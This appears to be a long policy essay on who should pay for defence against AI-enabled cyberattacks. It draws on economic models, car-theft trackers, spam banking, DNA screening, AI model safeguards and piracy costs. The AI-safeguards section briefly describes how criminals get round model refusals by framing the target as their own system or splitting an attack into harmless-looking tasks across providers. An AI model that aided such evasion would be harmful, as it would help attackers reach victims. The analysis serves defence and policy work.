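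The government could choose which aircraft to protect because it knew which ones it was sending to Iraq, whereas clinics don't know in advance which of them will be attacked. A government could still give priority to the places where a break-in would do the most harm, helping a hospital before a hobby site. The Air Transport Association warned that protecting only some aircraft would direct terrorists toward the others. Attackers who can search thousands of networks cheaply may find the unprotected ones even faster.

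The missile case cannot settle whether to charge AI developers, because the missiles had no commercial developer in the sense that AI models do. Governments ordered the weapons for their armies and sometimes gave them away. The United States supplied more than 1,000 Stinger missiles to Afghan fighters in the 1980s and later helped pay to recover or destroy loose missiles. That supports public funding for the clean-up, since the public's representatives had helped create the danger.

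An AI developer that sells access to its model earns money each time someone uses it and can refuse a customer who seems to be planning an attack, so a charge on the developer could change its future behavior. Charging missile makers in 2003 would have come too late to affect weapons they had delivered 20 years earlier. Open-weight models that criminals have already downloaded are more like those missiles. A charge on their developers could help pay for defense, but the criminals would still have their copies.

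## Whether one target's defense protects or endangers the others

The airlines' lobby warned that putting jammers on some aircraft would direct terrorists toward the rest. If so, passengers on the protected planes would be safer partly because other passengers were in more danger. Protection can also make other targets safer, as when an owner patches a server that hackers would have used to attack other sites.

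When targets decide what defenses to buy, they usually ignore the effects on others. If a defense also protects others, targets left alone buy too little of it, which is a good reason for a subsidy. But targets may buy too much of a defense that sends attackers elsewhere, and a subsidy could add to the waste.

### Losses that arrive through a partner

Kunreuther and Heal (2002) begin *Interdependent Security* with airlines that transfer luggage to one another. An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag from a careless airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that started in Malta and changed planes in Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport.

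Companies that trust each other's email have a similar problem. Suppose two companies regularly bill each other. Each year, an unprotected company has a chance *p* of losing an amount *L* to thieves who break into its systems. Thieves may also use its email account to send its partner a false bill, and the partner has a yearly chance *q* of losing *L* that way. Protection costs *c* and keeps thieves out of a company's own systems, but the company can still fall for a false bill from an unprotected partner. As in Kunreuther and Heal's model, a company that suffers both attacks loses *L* only once.

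If its partner has protection, a company saves *pL* by buying its own, so it buys when *c* is less than *pL*. If the partner has none, the company buys only when *c* is less than *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Protection is worth less in this case because, in some of the years when it would stop a break-in, the company loses the money through its partner anyway.

With *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.5, *L* = 100 and *c* = 15, each company expects the following yearly cost.

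| | Partner has protection | Partner has none |
|---|---|---|
| Company buys protection | 15 | 65 |
| Company goes without | 20 | 60 |

If both targets buy protection, each pays 15, and a target that dropped its protection would raise its own cost to 20. If neither buys, each expects to lose 60, and a target that bought protection alone would raise its own cost to 65. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither target can gain by changing only its own choice, even though each target's cost is four times as high when neither buys.

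A small subsidy can move the companies from the bad situation to the good one. If a government pays one company slightly more than 5 toward its protection, that company will buy it even with an unprotected partner. The partner will then buy its own at the full price of 15, because doing so saves it 20. The two companies' combined cost falls from 120 to 30. If protection cost 25, neither company would buy it even with a protected partner, so the government would have to subsidize both.

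The trap is narrower when harm spreads less easily. In a computer network, Kunreuther and Heal assume that *q* is no larger than *p*, since a virus has to infect one machine before it can reach the next. If *q* is 0.1 in the example, a company with one unprotected partner will pay up to 18 for protection, so both companies buy it at 15. But the trap returns in larger networks, because a company with *m* unprotected partners will pay only up to *p*(1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>*L*, which is 14.6 for three partners and about 7 for ten.

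Kunreuther and Heal also consider remedies that need no public money. A company that had to compensate its partner would buy protection at any price below (*p* + *q*)*L*, or 70 in the example. But someone would have to prove where the loss began, and investigators needed months to trace the Lockerbie bag. A single insurer covering both companies could require both to buy protection. An industry association could tell its members to refuse bags from airlines that don't screen them. A large company could refuse to deal with unprotected suppliers, but small suppliers would then have to pay for protection they may not be able to afford.

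### Targets that stand between others

Some targets' defenses do much more than others' to protect their neighbors. *Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) models an infection that starts at one member of a network and spreads through the connections between members. Each member pays for some chance of being immune. If every path between two members runs through a third, the third is a gatekeeper for them, and its immunity protects each from infections that start with the other.

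Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when an attack starts at a random member and everyone spends little, all members spend less than would be best for the network as a whole. The shortfall is largest for the members that protect the most others, because each member bases its spending on its own exposure. A grant to a billing company that connects 1,000 clinics might therefore do more good than the same sum divided among the clinics.

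In the network model, spending by one member lets others spend less, whereas in Kunreuther and Heal's it encourages them to spend more. The difference arises because immunity in the network model stops infections from anywhere, so a member needs it less when its neighbors have it. In the billing example, protection doesn't stop a false bill from a partner, so a company gains more from protection once its partner is safe. A government that subsidizes one company should therefore ask whether the company's partners can protect themselves against an attack that comes through that company.

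### When a lock only moves the burglar

Suppose a gang has time to rob one of ten similar firms each year and takes $100,000. If it chooses at random, each firm expects to lose $10,000 a year. A better lock costs $8,000 a year. The gang can break the lock but prefers a firm without one.

The first firm to buy the lock saves $10,000, so the purchase looks sensible. The gang now chooses among the other nine, whose expected loss rises to about $11,100 each. Together they lose an extra $10,000, exactly what the first firm saved. This gives them an even stronger reason to buy locks, and eventually all ten firms have one. With no easier target, the gang again picks a firm at random. The firms spend $80,000 a year on locks and still lose $100,000.

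If the government pays half the price, firms will buy locks that cost almost $20,000, since their own share is still below $10,000. Total spending on locks could approach $200,000 a year, twice what the gang steals.

Acemoglu and colleagues found the same effect in their network model when they let an attacker see everyone's defenses and choose where to start. More protection at one member shifts the attack to another, so members may spend too much. They do not always overspend, because protection also stops infections from spreading, and either effect can be larger.

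Real defenses usually stop some attacks and move others. In the example, the first lock is worth its price to the ten firms as a group only if less than 20% of the robberies it prevents at one firm move to another. This percentage is hard to measure, but studies of car theft have come fairly close to doing so.

### Trackers that thieves couldn't see

Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. If someone steals the car, the police switch on the signal and follow it. American cars with Lojack carried no sign of it, so thieves couldn't know which ones to avoid.

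Lojack started in Massachusetts in 1986 and reached other markets later, which let the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt compare places before and after it arrived. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) summarizes their results. Car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other crimes did not change appreciably when Lojack arrived, so a general decline in crime is an unlikely explanation.

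Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three trackers in a central city prevented one car theft a year. Police recovered 95% of stolen cars with trackers, compared with roughly 60% of all stolen cars, and made arrests three times as often. In Los Angeles, police followed the signals to 53 workshops that took stolen cars apart for resale.

By a rough estimate, the buyer of a Lojack tracker got less than a tenth of its benefit, which makes it a textbook case for a subsidy. A theft cost about $4,000 without Lojack and $1,000 with it. Assuming a 2% chance of theft each year, the tracker would save the car's owner or insurer an average of $60 a year. It would save other people about $1,300 a year by preventing one-third of a $4,000 theft each year. Some insurers offered discounts for Lojack, but these were much too small to reflect the benefit to others.

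### Trackers that thieves knew about

In Mexico, Ford paid to install the same device in certain new models, first in one state and then in three more. Its dealers advertised which models had it, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to find out what the thieves did instead.

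Gonzalez-Navarro compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for separate trends in each state. Comparing protected cars with unprotected ones could have overstated the tracker's benefit. Suppose each group suffers 50 thefts a year and the tracker shifts ten of them from protected cars to unprotected ones. The counts become 40 and 60, so the tracker seems to have prevented 20 thefts when it has prevented none.

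| Cars | Estimated change in thefts per year |
|---|---|
| Models with Lojack, in the four Lojack states | 119 fewer (48%) |
| The same models, in other states | 22 more (52%) |
| Other models, in the Lojack states | No clear change |
| Other models, in other states | No clear change |

About 18% of the prevented thefts moved to other states. Theft risk for those models rose most in the nearest states, by 156%. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes this to thieves supplying a spare-parts market, where buyers needed parts from particular models wherever the cars came from.

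At 18%, the lock in the earlier example would be just worth buying, but that figure is uncertain. For other models in the Lojack states, the best estimate was 298 fewer thefts a year, with a standard error of 236. The data are therefore also consistent with an increase of more than 100 thefts a year, which would cancel most or all of the gain. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), an earlier draft of the study, had instead concluded that most of the prevented thefts moved to neighboring states.

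Police can protect a place as visibly as Ford protected its cars. After terrorists bombed the main Jewish center in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government put a round-the-clock police guard on every Jewish institution in the city. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found that car theft fell sharply close to the guards, with no appreciable effect farther away, so they saw no wider protection and no obvious displacement. But Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, pointed out that the government had moved police from unguarded blocks to guarded ones. If thefts rose where the police had left, comparing the blocks would overstate how much the guards reduced theft.

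Together, the Lojack studies suggest that the same device can protect or endanger other car owners, depending on whether thieves can tell which cars have it. Much of a computer's protection is visible, since attackers can often test remotely whether it has been patched. Decoy servers like GreyNoise's are closer to a hidden tracker, because attackers can't easily tell them from real ones. But they are probably a weaker deterrent, since a hacker who picks a decoy may lose only an internet address, while a car thief who picks the wrong car may go to prison.

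### Sharing warnings

Reports of what attackers are doing help other targets without diverting attackers toward them. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) argues that companies spend too much on their own defenses and too little on sharing such reports.

In Bono's model, one attacker and one defender both invest in AI. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and also makes the defender's AI less effective, because the attacker studies the defense and works around it. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. A defender who spends more therefore also gives the attacker more to gain from adapting.

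The defender has to watch *N* possible ways in, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. Bono calculates how much an extra unit of the attacker's AI changes the risk of a break-in, compared with an extra unit of the defender's. A ratio below 1 favors the defender. If a fixed security staff has to divide its attention equally, the ratio at the start of the contest is

*R* = *R*<sub>1</sub> × *N* / (1 + *γ*(*N* − 1)),

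where *R*<sub>1</sub> is the ratio with a single way in and *γ* measures how much a warning from one place helps the staff detect attacks in another. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose *R*<sub>1</sub> is 0.5 and there are ten ways in. If warnings from one place are useless elsewhere (*γ* = 0), the ratio is 5, which strongly favors the attacker. If *γ* is 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.9. If every warning is fully useful everywhere (*γ* = 1), the ratio is 0.5 again, and the number of ways in no longer matters.

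Bono extends this reasoning from one organization to many without formally modeling them. The claim that they overspend on private defense assumes the attacker picks the most rewarding target, so each company spends to be less attractive than the next. Bono describes the claim that they share too little as "an economic argument by analogy". It is still the safer claim, because a warning can help other companies whether the attacker picks one target or tries them all.

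Victims can have little incentive to share information about an attack. Suppose a campaign would rob 100 protected clinics, but the first ten victims report it and the warning lets all the other clinics block it. The report saves $90 million, but the ten victims gain nothing because the gang has already robbed them. If reporting takes each of them $5,000 of staff time, they may not bother, although reimbursing all ten would cost $50,000.

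The PHP attacks are some evidence that such warnings help. Most of the new addresses that CrowdSec saw on the morning after the patch had recently been used against another flaw, so a website with a shared list of those addresses could have blocked them before their first request. Attackers can rent new addresses, so this advantage would shrink if everyone used the list, much as Bono's model predicts.

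Sharing signals also has limits that money won't remove. Bono notes that when hackers corrupt a supplier's software, shared signals can't stop the corrupted update from reaching customers, though they can help customers notice what the hackers do next. A sharing center that charges for membership, as the one for American towns now does, may lose small towns' reports as well as their fees.

### Attackers who can try every target

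The gang in the lock example moves to another firm because it has time to rob only one. Displacement generally depends on a limit like this. If the gang could rob all ten firms every year, one firm's lock would make no difference to the other nine. Bono's attacker also picks a single best target, so the argument that companies overspend doesn't apply to an attacker who tries every target.

The original clinic example assumed a gang with no limit on how many clinics it could exploit. It broke into 5% of the 10,000 clinics if they were unprotected and 1% if they were protected. But after breaking in, the gang may still have to find the valuable files, negotiate the ransom and launder the money. Suppose it can do this at no more than 300 clinics a year, and that a break-in it doesn't pursue costs the clinic nothing. The table adds the $20,000 each protected clinic spends to the $1 million each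 exploited clinic loses.

| Clinics with protection | Spending on protection | Total cost if the gang can exploit 300 break-ins | Total cost if it can exploit them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $300 million | $500 million |
| Half | $100 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| All | $200 million | $300 million | $300 million |

When the gang can exploit only 300 break-ins, protecting the first half of the clinics does not reduce the group's losses. Break-ins fall from 500 to 300, but the gang can exploit all 300, and the risk to each unprotected clinic rises from 3% to 5%. Protecting the other half reduces losses just enough to bring the group's total cost, including protection, back to where it began. Every clinic would still buy protection, because it always saves the buyer at least $24,000.

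If AI lets the gang negotiate with every victim, one clinic's protection no longer shifts losses to another. Each purchase of protection then lowers the total cost, and clinics have no reason to overspend. Cheap AI may therefore weaken the argument that subsidies fund a contest between targets to shift losses onto each other, although it also raises the cost of going without protection.

The attacks on PHP fit this pattern at the first stage, since the attackers even tried decoys with nothing worth stealing. Acemoglu and colleagues note that when attackers ignore defenses in choosing targets, the results are very similar to those of random attacks, which lead to too little protection when infections can spread. But few of the attempts on PHP succeeded, so they show little about how many victims a gang can exploit at once.

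Companies that use the same AI model may also share its weaknesses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve researchers, models financial firms whose AI agents all depend on one underlying model. An attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit every firm, so the potential gain grows with the number of firms while the cost of finding the flaw stays the same. Firms that can infect one another then spend too little on prevention. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration, so their analysis gives a reason to expect underspending but doesn't estimate its size.

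Some attackers want one particular victim, as when a foreign government wants a certain ministry's files. Bono expects such an attacker to stay with the target and switch to simpler methods that are harder to detect. The defense then moves the attack within one organization, which bears the cost and gets the benefit. Lohn (2025) reviewed dozens of arguments about AI and hacking in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* and found no single answer to whether AI favors attackers or defenders. Whether one target's defense protects or endangers the others probably has no single answer either.

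### What data would tell

To distinguish these patterns, researchers need to know how losses among unprotected targets change when others buy protection. If losses rise, attackers are moving to them. If losses fall, the protection is spreading to them. If losses stay the same, each defense mostly protects its owner.

To tell whether one target's defense protects or endangers the others, researchers need records of successful break-ins, the money lost, which precautions each target had in place, and when it adopted them. They can't rely on counts of attempted attacks, because an attacker who can try everyone for almost nothing has no reason to stop trying protected targets. Insurers hold much of this information about their customers, but their records would leave out the small organizations that have no insurance.

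A government could produce better evidence by phasing in a subsidy. It might offer free protection to a tenth of the clinics in some regions, half in others and none in the rest, assigning the regions at random. If the gang can exploit only 300 break-ins, 5,000 unprotected clinics would suffer about 150 costly attacks a year when no clinic is protected and about 250 when the other 5,000 are. A difference that large should show up within a year or two if the campaigns are regular.

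Choosing a comparison group would be harder than in Mexico, where cars in distant states were probably out of the thieves' reach. Distance hardly matters to hackers, so a gang turned away in one region could attack clinics in all the others. Researchers could instead compare clinics that use different appointment software, since an exploit for one program usually fails on another. But a gang with a capable AI model might write a second exploit, and then displaced attacks would reach the comparison group too.

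## Whether attacks can be stopped more cheaply at their source

A gang that writes its exploits with an AI model needs that model no matter how many clinics it attacks. If the developer could block the gang's access, one safeguard might spare all 10,000 clinics the cost of protecting themselves, and the developer would be the least-cost avoider. This assumes the model is a choke point, a stage that many attacks must pass through and few parties control. The banks that spammers used were a choke point, and researchers recorded what happened when companies began to close it.

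### What spam earned and what it cost

Spammers send much of their email through botnets, networks of computers that criminals have hijacked. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, reports that one botnet sent about a third of all spam in 2010 and made its owners roughly $2.7 million. Worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion.

That is about 370 times as much, but it compares the revenue from a third of the spam with the spending to prevent all of it. If the other two-thirds earned money at the same rate, spammers made about $8 million in total and the ratio was closer to 120. Filters also catch fraudulent messages that do more harm than advertisements for pills, so some of the billion dollars paid for protection against other crimes.

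A separate estimate for another botnet, Storm, gives a similar income. In *The Economics of Spam*, Schneier quotes researchers who calculated that Storm's pharmacy advertisements would bring in roughly $3.5 million a year if they never paused. The figure is rough because they could observe only about 1.5% of the network and had to scale up.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that countries should spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals, since a few gangs were behind many of the incidents. But gang members often lived abroad, and Russia had not cooperated enough for police to arrest the spammers. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they repeated their work seven years later. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* estimates that new computer crimes cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year and payment frauds cost tens of dollars. Defending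 against the botnets and other infrastructure behind both adds an estimated tens of dollars to that.

### The banks behind the spam

Police in Western countries couldn't reach the spammers, but Western companies handled payments from the spammers' customers. "Click Trajectories," a 2011 study, followed the business from the email to the delivered goods. The researchers bought pills, herbal products, fake watches and counterfeit software from sites advertised in spam, and noted which companies supplied the web addresses, servers and banking. Three banks handled payments for the goods in more than 95% of the spam.

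In *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), several of the same researchers then tested whether cutting off the banks would work. They explain that a seller who lost a web address could replace it within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank could take weeks. The old bank might also keep hundreds of thousands of dollars it had held back in case customers demanded refunds. Without card payments, the seller could not pay spammers their commission, typically 40% of each pharmacy sale.

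The method was cheap. A company made a test purchase of a counterfeit of its own product from the site, for a few tens of dollars, and reported the sale to Visa or Mastercard. The card network identified the seller's bank and threatened to fine the bank if it didn't act. In all but a handful of cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days. McCoy and colleagues kept placing orders to see what sellers did after an account closed, whether or not anyone had complained about it.

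| Closed accounts | Seller used another account at the same bank | Seller moved to a different bank | No further purchase succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, no complaint (44) | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, after a complaint (16) | 13% | 50% | 38% |
| Pharmacies, no complaint (141) | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacies, after a complaint (32) | 9% | 78% | 13% |

Complaints drove sellers of counterfeit software out of business, according to messages on the sellers' forums. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the campaign's persistence in targeting every software seller and each new account as it opened. The numbers in the table are small but consistent with this.

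The pharmacies mostly found another bank, but a forced move could cost them more than $1 million in withheld funds. Some began to demand photo identification to keep out test buyers, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders now went through. Pharmacies also increasingly disguised their payments. In 2010 close to 90% of these payments carried the correct code for their type of business, but by mid-2012 almost 70% carried a false one, such as the code for groceries or cosmetics. Two software sellers instead stopped selling the products of the company that had complained.

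Seven years after the first study of cybercrime's costs, Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* reported that trade in counterfeit drugs and pirated software had fallen. Pressure on the banks may have contributed, though cheap legal subscriptions probably did too. But in 2025, Virus Bulletin's *The dark prescription* described thousands of fraudulent pharmacy sites that belonged to a single group and still used spam.

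The companies that paid for the test purchases were losing sales to counterfeiters, so they had a reason to continue. People who received the spam benefited without paying, but they still needed filters, so source controls may not replace the targets' own defenses.

Spammers were also unusually easy to hurt because they earned so little. Google (2015) describes a similar effort against people who registered fake accounts in bulk, which raised the black-market price of those accounts by 30% to 40%. That increase matters to a spammer, but the gang in the clinic example spends $5,000 on a campaign that costs its victims $100 million. If the gang's costs rose by 40%, it would spend $7,000 and continue.

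### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, and someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus might try to do the same. A supplier can compare each order with the DNA of known pathogens and check who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this screening to the years after 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

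Screening costs money on every order, even though nearly every customer is innocent. Suppose, with invented figures, that suppliers fill two million orders a year and screening costs $5 per order, or $10 million a year in total. If preparing a hospital for a man-made epidemic cost $100,000 a year, preparing 6,000 hospitals would cost $600 million a year. Screening would be much cheaper, provided it worked well enough for hospitals to prepare less.

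A supplier that skips screening saves the $5 and can undercut its rivals, so careful suppliers have a commercial reason to want a law requiring it. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers joined the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in asking Congress for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI executives were asking for controls on another industry, although AI is one reason people worry about synthetic DNA.

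American rules so far reach only research that the federal government pays for. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* made the use of screened suppliers a condition of federal money for the life sciences, and a May 2025 executive order told agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarizes what it requires:

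- Researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must check customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New desktop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
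- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills would cover the whole market, but Congress has passed neither.

王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that biosecurity experts see other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could split an order into pieces too short to be screened and spread them among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for desktop machines don't apply to the many already in laboratories, and that people can alter DNA without ordering any. The government assigned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test the screening systems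 but didn't guarantee funding. Even so, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

Screening in other countries matters because DNA is easy to ship. The European Commission has put screening into a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes efforts in Britain and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers. Banks far from the United States complied with Visa's demands for much the same reason.

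*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that more than 80% of suppliers should screen by 2030 and that 90% should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened, 90% of those were competent, and a criminal picked a supplier at random, the chance of detection would be 72%. It would be close to zero if the criminal knew which suppliers didn't screen. Monrad and colleagues therefore want rules that make this hard to find out, much as car thieves in Boston couldn't tell which cars had a tracker. But honest researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, and a list of certified suppliers would also help a criminal narrow the search.

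### Safeguards in AI models

AI developers try to control misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests and running automated monitors that look for signs of hacking in customers' requests. They can also ban misusers' accounts, check customers' identities, and keep the strongest models for selected organizations. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025. Most of these measures are voluntary.

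A model's refusal stops a careless criminal, but a more careful one can describe the target as their own system, or split the attack into small tasks that each look harmless, as Esvelt fears someone could do with DNA. The attacker might give each task to a different company's model, so that no company sees the whole plan.

A ban works only if the banned person can't easily come back. Researchers once spent about $5,000 on some 120,000 fake Twitter accounts and helped the company detect similar ones. Just after Twitter acted, 90% of the fake accounts the researchers bought were already suspended on delivery. Two weeks later the share had fallen to 50% because the sellers had started to adapt. Identity checks should make bans on AI accounts last longer, because they make an account slower to replace, as a bank account is.

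All of these safeguards also inconvenience honest customers. Suppose a model receives a million security-related requests a month, 1,000 of them from criminals, and its filter blocks 90% of the criminal requests and 2% of the others. The filter then blocks 900 criminal requests and almost 20,000 honest ones. This may still be worthwhile if each of the 900 would have led to attacks on thousands of clinics, but people who do security work lose time and get no compensation for it.

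Surnow reports that prominent security researchers have complained that guardrails make public models nearly useless for their work. A developer can exempt people whose identity and job it has checked, but the guardrails still hinder anyone who does this work without the right credentials. A volunteer who maintains free software may find it harder to prove a professional need than an employee of a large bank.

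### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos is the clearest case so far of a developer holding back a model because of its hacking ability, but the idea is older. Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, written around 2024, recommended that developers use a new bug-finding model privately on widely used software and release it only after the repairs had reached users. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) argued that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, and that giving defenders early access could help reverse this.

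The 50 or so organizations that could use Mythos in its first two months all ran critical infrastructure, and most of the roughly 200 that had access later were large multinationals. Anthropic chose them because many people depend on them and because their security was strong enough to keep the model from leaking. Both reasons make sense, but the choice left out almost everyone else who might be attacked. Surnow also mentions reports that unauthorized people had used Mythos anyway.

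The White House then tried to restrict access further by keeping Mythos from foreign firms, and the Commerce Department's export control office sent Anthropic a letter restricting Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. The order was so abrupt that Anthropic had to block access to both models broadly. The US government later reversed course. Surnow criticizes it for never clearly explaining its reasons or criteria.

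Keeping a defensive tool from foreigners can also hurt Americans, because people abroad maintain much of the free software that American companies use. If those maintainers can't search for flaws, the flaws stay in place for everybody. Surnow suggests that AI companies, or a third party they trust, could scan the networks of small and foreign firms without handing over the model. This would spread the benefit with less risk of a leak, though somebody would have to pay for the scans and for acting on the results.

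### The lag of open-weight models

A developer can't refuse requests or ban customers once people run the model on their own computers. These controls therefore work only until criminals can download a model good enough for the attack they plan. In late 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the strongest paid ones in general ability.

The lag in hacking could be longer or shorter than that, and it probably differs between kinds of attack. Writing an exploit for a published flaw is comparatively easy. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that one of its authors did it within hours using a paid model from 2024, and the open-weight models of 2026 are stronger. Restricting Mythos probably doesn't delay such attacks at all. Finding a new chain of faults like the one in PHP is much harder, so a lag of several months is plausible for that kind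 of attack.

A useful test would give open and restricted models the same unpublished flaws and record how long after each restricted model's first success an open model could match it. The test would have to account for the user's skill, since an expert can get more out of a weaker model than a beginner gets out of a strong one. General mathematics or programming scores can't replace this test.

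Theft of a model would end the lag immediately. So would a rival that sold an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI is among the companies that have built models able to carry out attacks. Criminals need only one supplier, so a careful developer can't protect the clinics alone. A legal duty on every developer, or liability for weak safeguards, would deal with careless sellers. But neither would recall a model that had already been downloaded, whereas the missiles that the United States bought back couldn't be used again once they were destroyed.

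In the spam case, a counterfeiter dropped by one bank had few others to choose from, and each new account took time and left money at risk. But a criminal banned by one AI developer can switch to a free model the same day. The developer of the strongest model is probably the least-cost avoider for attacks that only its model can perform, and only until other models catch up.

### What a delay is worth

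Suppose a new model can exploit an unknown flaw in the clinics' appointment software. If criminals use the model against all 10,000 clinics before any are protected, they will break into 5% of them and cause $500 million in losses. A safeguard that costs the developer $30 million a year prevents this until an open-weight model can do the same.

If the clinics do nothing in the meantime, a six-month delay costs $15 million and the attack still causes $500 million of losses, only later. If the software maker uses the time to write its $2 million repair, and clinics spend $500 each to install it, many of them will be safe when the attack comes. In the table, half of the remaining clinics install the repair every 87 days. This assumed rate comes from Moody's figure for how long a median company takes to fix half of its exploited flaws, so it is only a rough guide to how fast a group of clinics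 would install one repair.

| Length of delay | Losses if nobody repairs | Losses if clinics repair | Net saving with repairs, after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| 3 months | $500 million | $242 million | $246 million |
| 6 months | $500 million | $117 million | $362 million |
| 12 months | $500 million | $27 million | $436 million |

The first three months of delay help more than the next nine, because the clinics that respond quickly will have installed the repair by the end of them. A longer delay mostly gives more time to clinics that may never install it. Helping the slowest clinics install the repair could soon be a better use of money than extending the safeguard.

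If attacks recur, a delay can save more than it costs even without repairs. When cheap campaigns come every year, the clinics spend $200 million a year on protection that they wouldn't need at the old rate. A six-month delay saves them $100 million, while the safeguard costs $15 million. But the yearly spending starts as soon as the delay ends, whereas the repair would remove it permanently.

The estimate with repairs assumes that publishing the repair doesn't set off the attack, but it often does, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw. According to Surnow, the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. At the pace in the table, about 1% of the clinics would have installed the repair within 1.5 days, and the losses would be $494 million. The delay is therefore most useful where the maker can update everyone's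 software at once, or where the models that criminals can already get aren't good enough to turn the patch into an exploit.

Owners may also waste the time. When CISA detected problems, owners usually did not fix them within the same year, according to a CISA report cited by the Center for AI Safety. Software maintainers have also struggled to keep up, even though AI developers offer them free scans. In early November 2026, 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had no known patch. At the pace of the previous five months, when Anthropic was limiting access to its Mythos models, maintainers would need almost four years to fix them, even if no new reports arrived.

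## How the cost was divided in piracy, card fraud and bank-transfer scams

Safeguards on AI models can delay some attacks, but somebody still has to pay for those that get through. Shipowners, shops and banks have argued over who should pay for piracy, copied cards and scams, and there are records of how the crime and the spending changed in each case. Rules that made a company bear losses it was able to prevent usually reduced the crime they covered, but some of the criminals moved to payments that the rules left out.

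### What Somali piracy cost

A few hundred men from a handful of Somali towns spent several years seizing merchant ships in the Indian Ocean and holding their crews for ransom. In 2011 they collected about $160 million for 31 ships, according to The World. The One Earth Future Foundation, a research group, put the total cost of piracy that year at $6.6 billion to $6.9 billion. *The Economic Cost of Piracy* (2012) attributes most of that cost to efforts to avoid attacks.

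| Cost in 2011 | Estimate | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Sailing faster | $2.7 billion | Shipping companies |
| Navies and other government measures | $1.3 billion | Governments |
| Armed guards and security equipment | $1.06 billion to $1.16 billion | Shipping companies |
| Insurance | $635 million | Shipping companies |
| Detours | $486 million to $680 million | Shipping companies |
| Ransoms | $160 million | Shipping companies and their insurers |
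| Everything else, including extra pay for crews | About $260 million | Mostly shipping companies |

The figures for speed and governments come from Reuters' *Higher speeds, hired guns drive Somali piracy cost* (2012), and those for guards, insurance and detours come from gCaptain's *By the Numbers*. The last row is the remainder of the total. The World reported that shipping companies carried about 80% of the cost and governments 20%.

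Pirates had never hijacked a ship travelling at 18 knots or faster, so container ships burned extra fuel to stay above that speed. Some slower tankers and bulk carriers kept close to the Indian coast instead. The cost estimates are rough. The foundation's figure for 2010 was as much as $5 billion higher than its figure for 2011, even though the average ransom rose in 2011, so part of the drop probably came from a change in how the foundation calculated the total. The estimates also cover only direct costs and leave out the harm that months of captivity did to the crews.

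### What ended the attacks

Shipping companies kept paying in 2012 but shifted toward armed guards. About half the ships in the region carried them, up from 30% the year before, and spending on them almost tripled to $1.53 billion, according to Bloomberg. Several countries, including Britain, had recently relaxed their rules against armed guards on merchant ships. Many owners who hired guards got a discount from their insurers.

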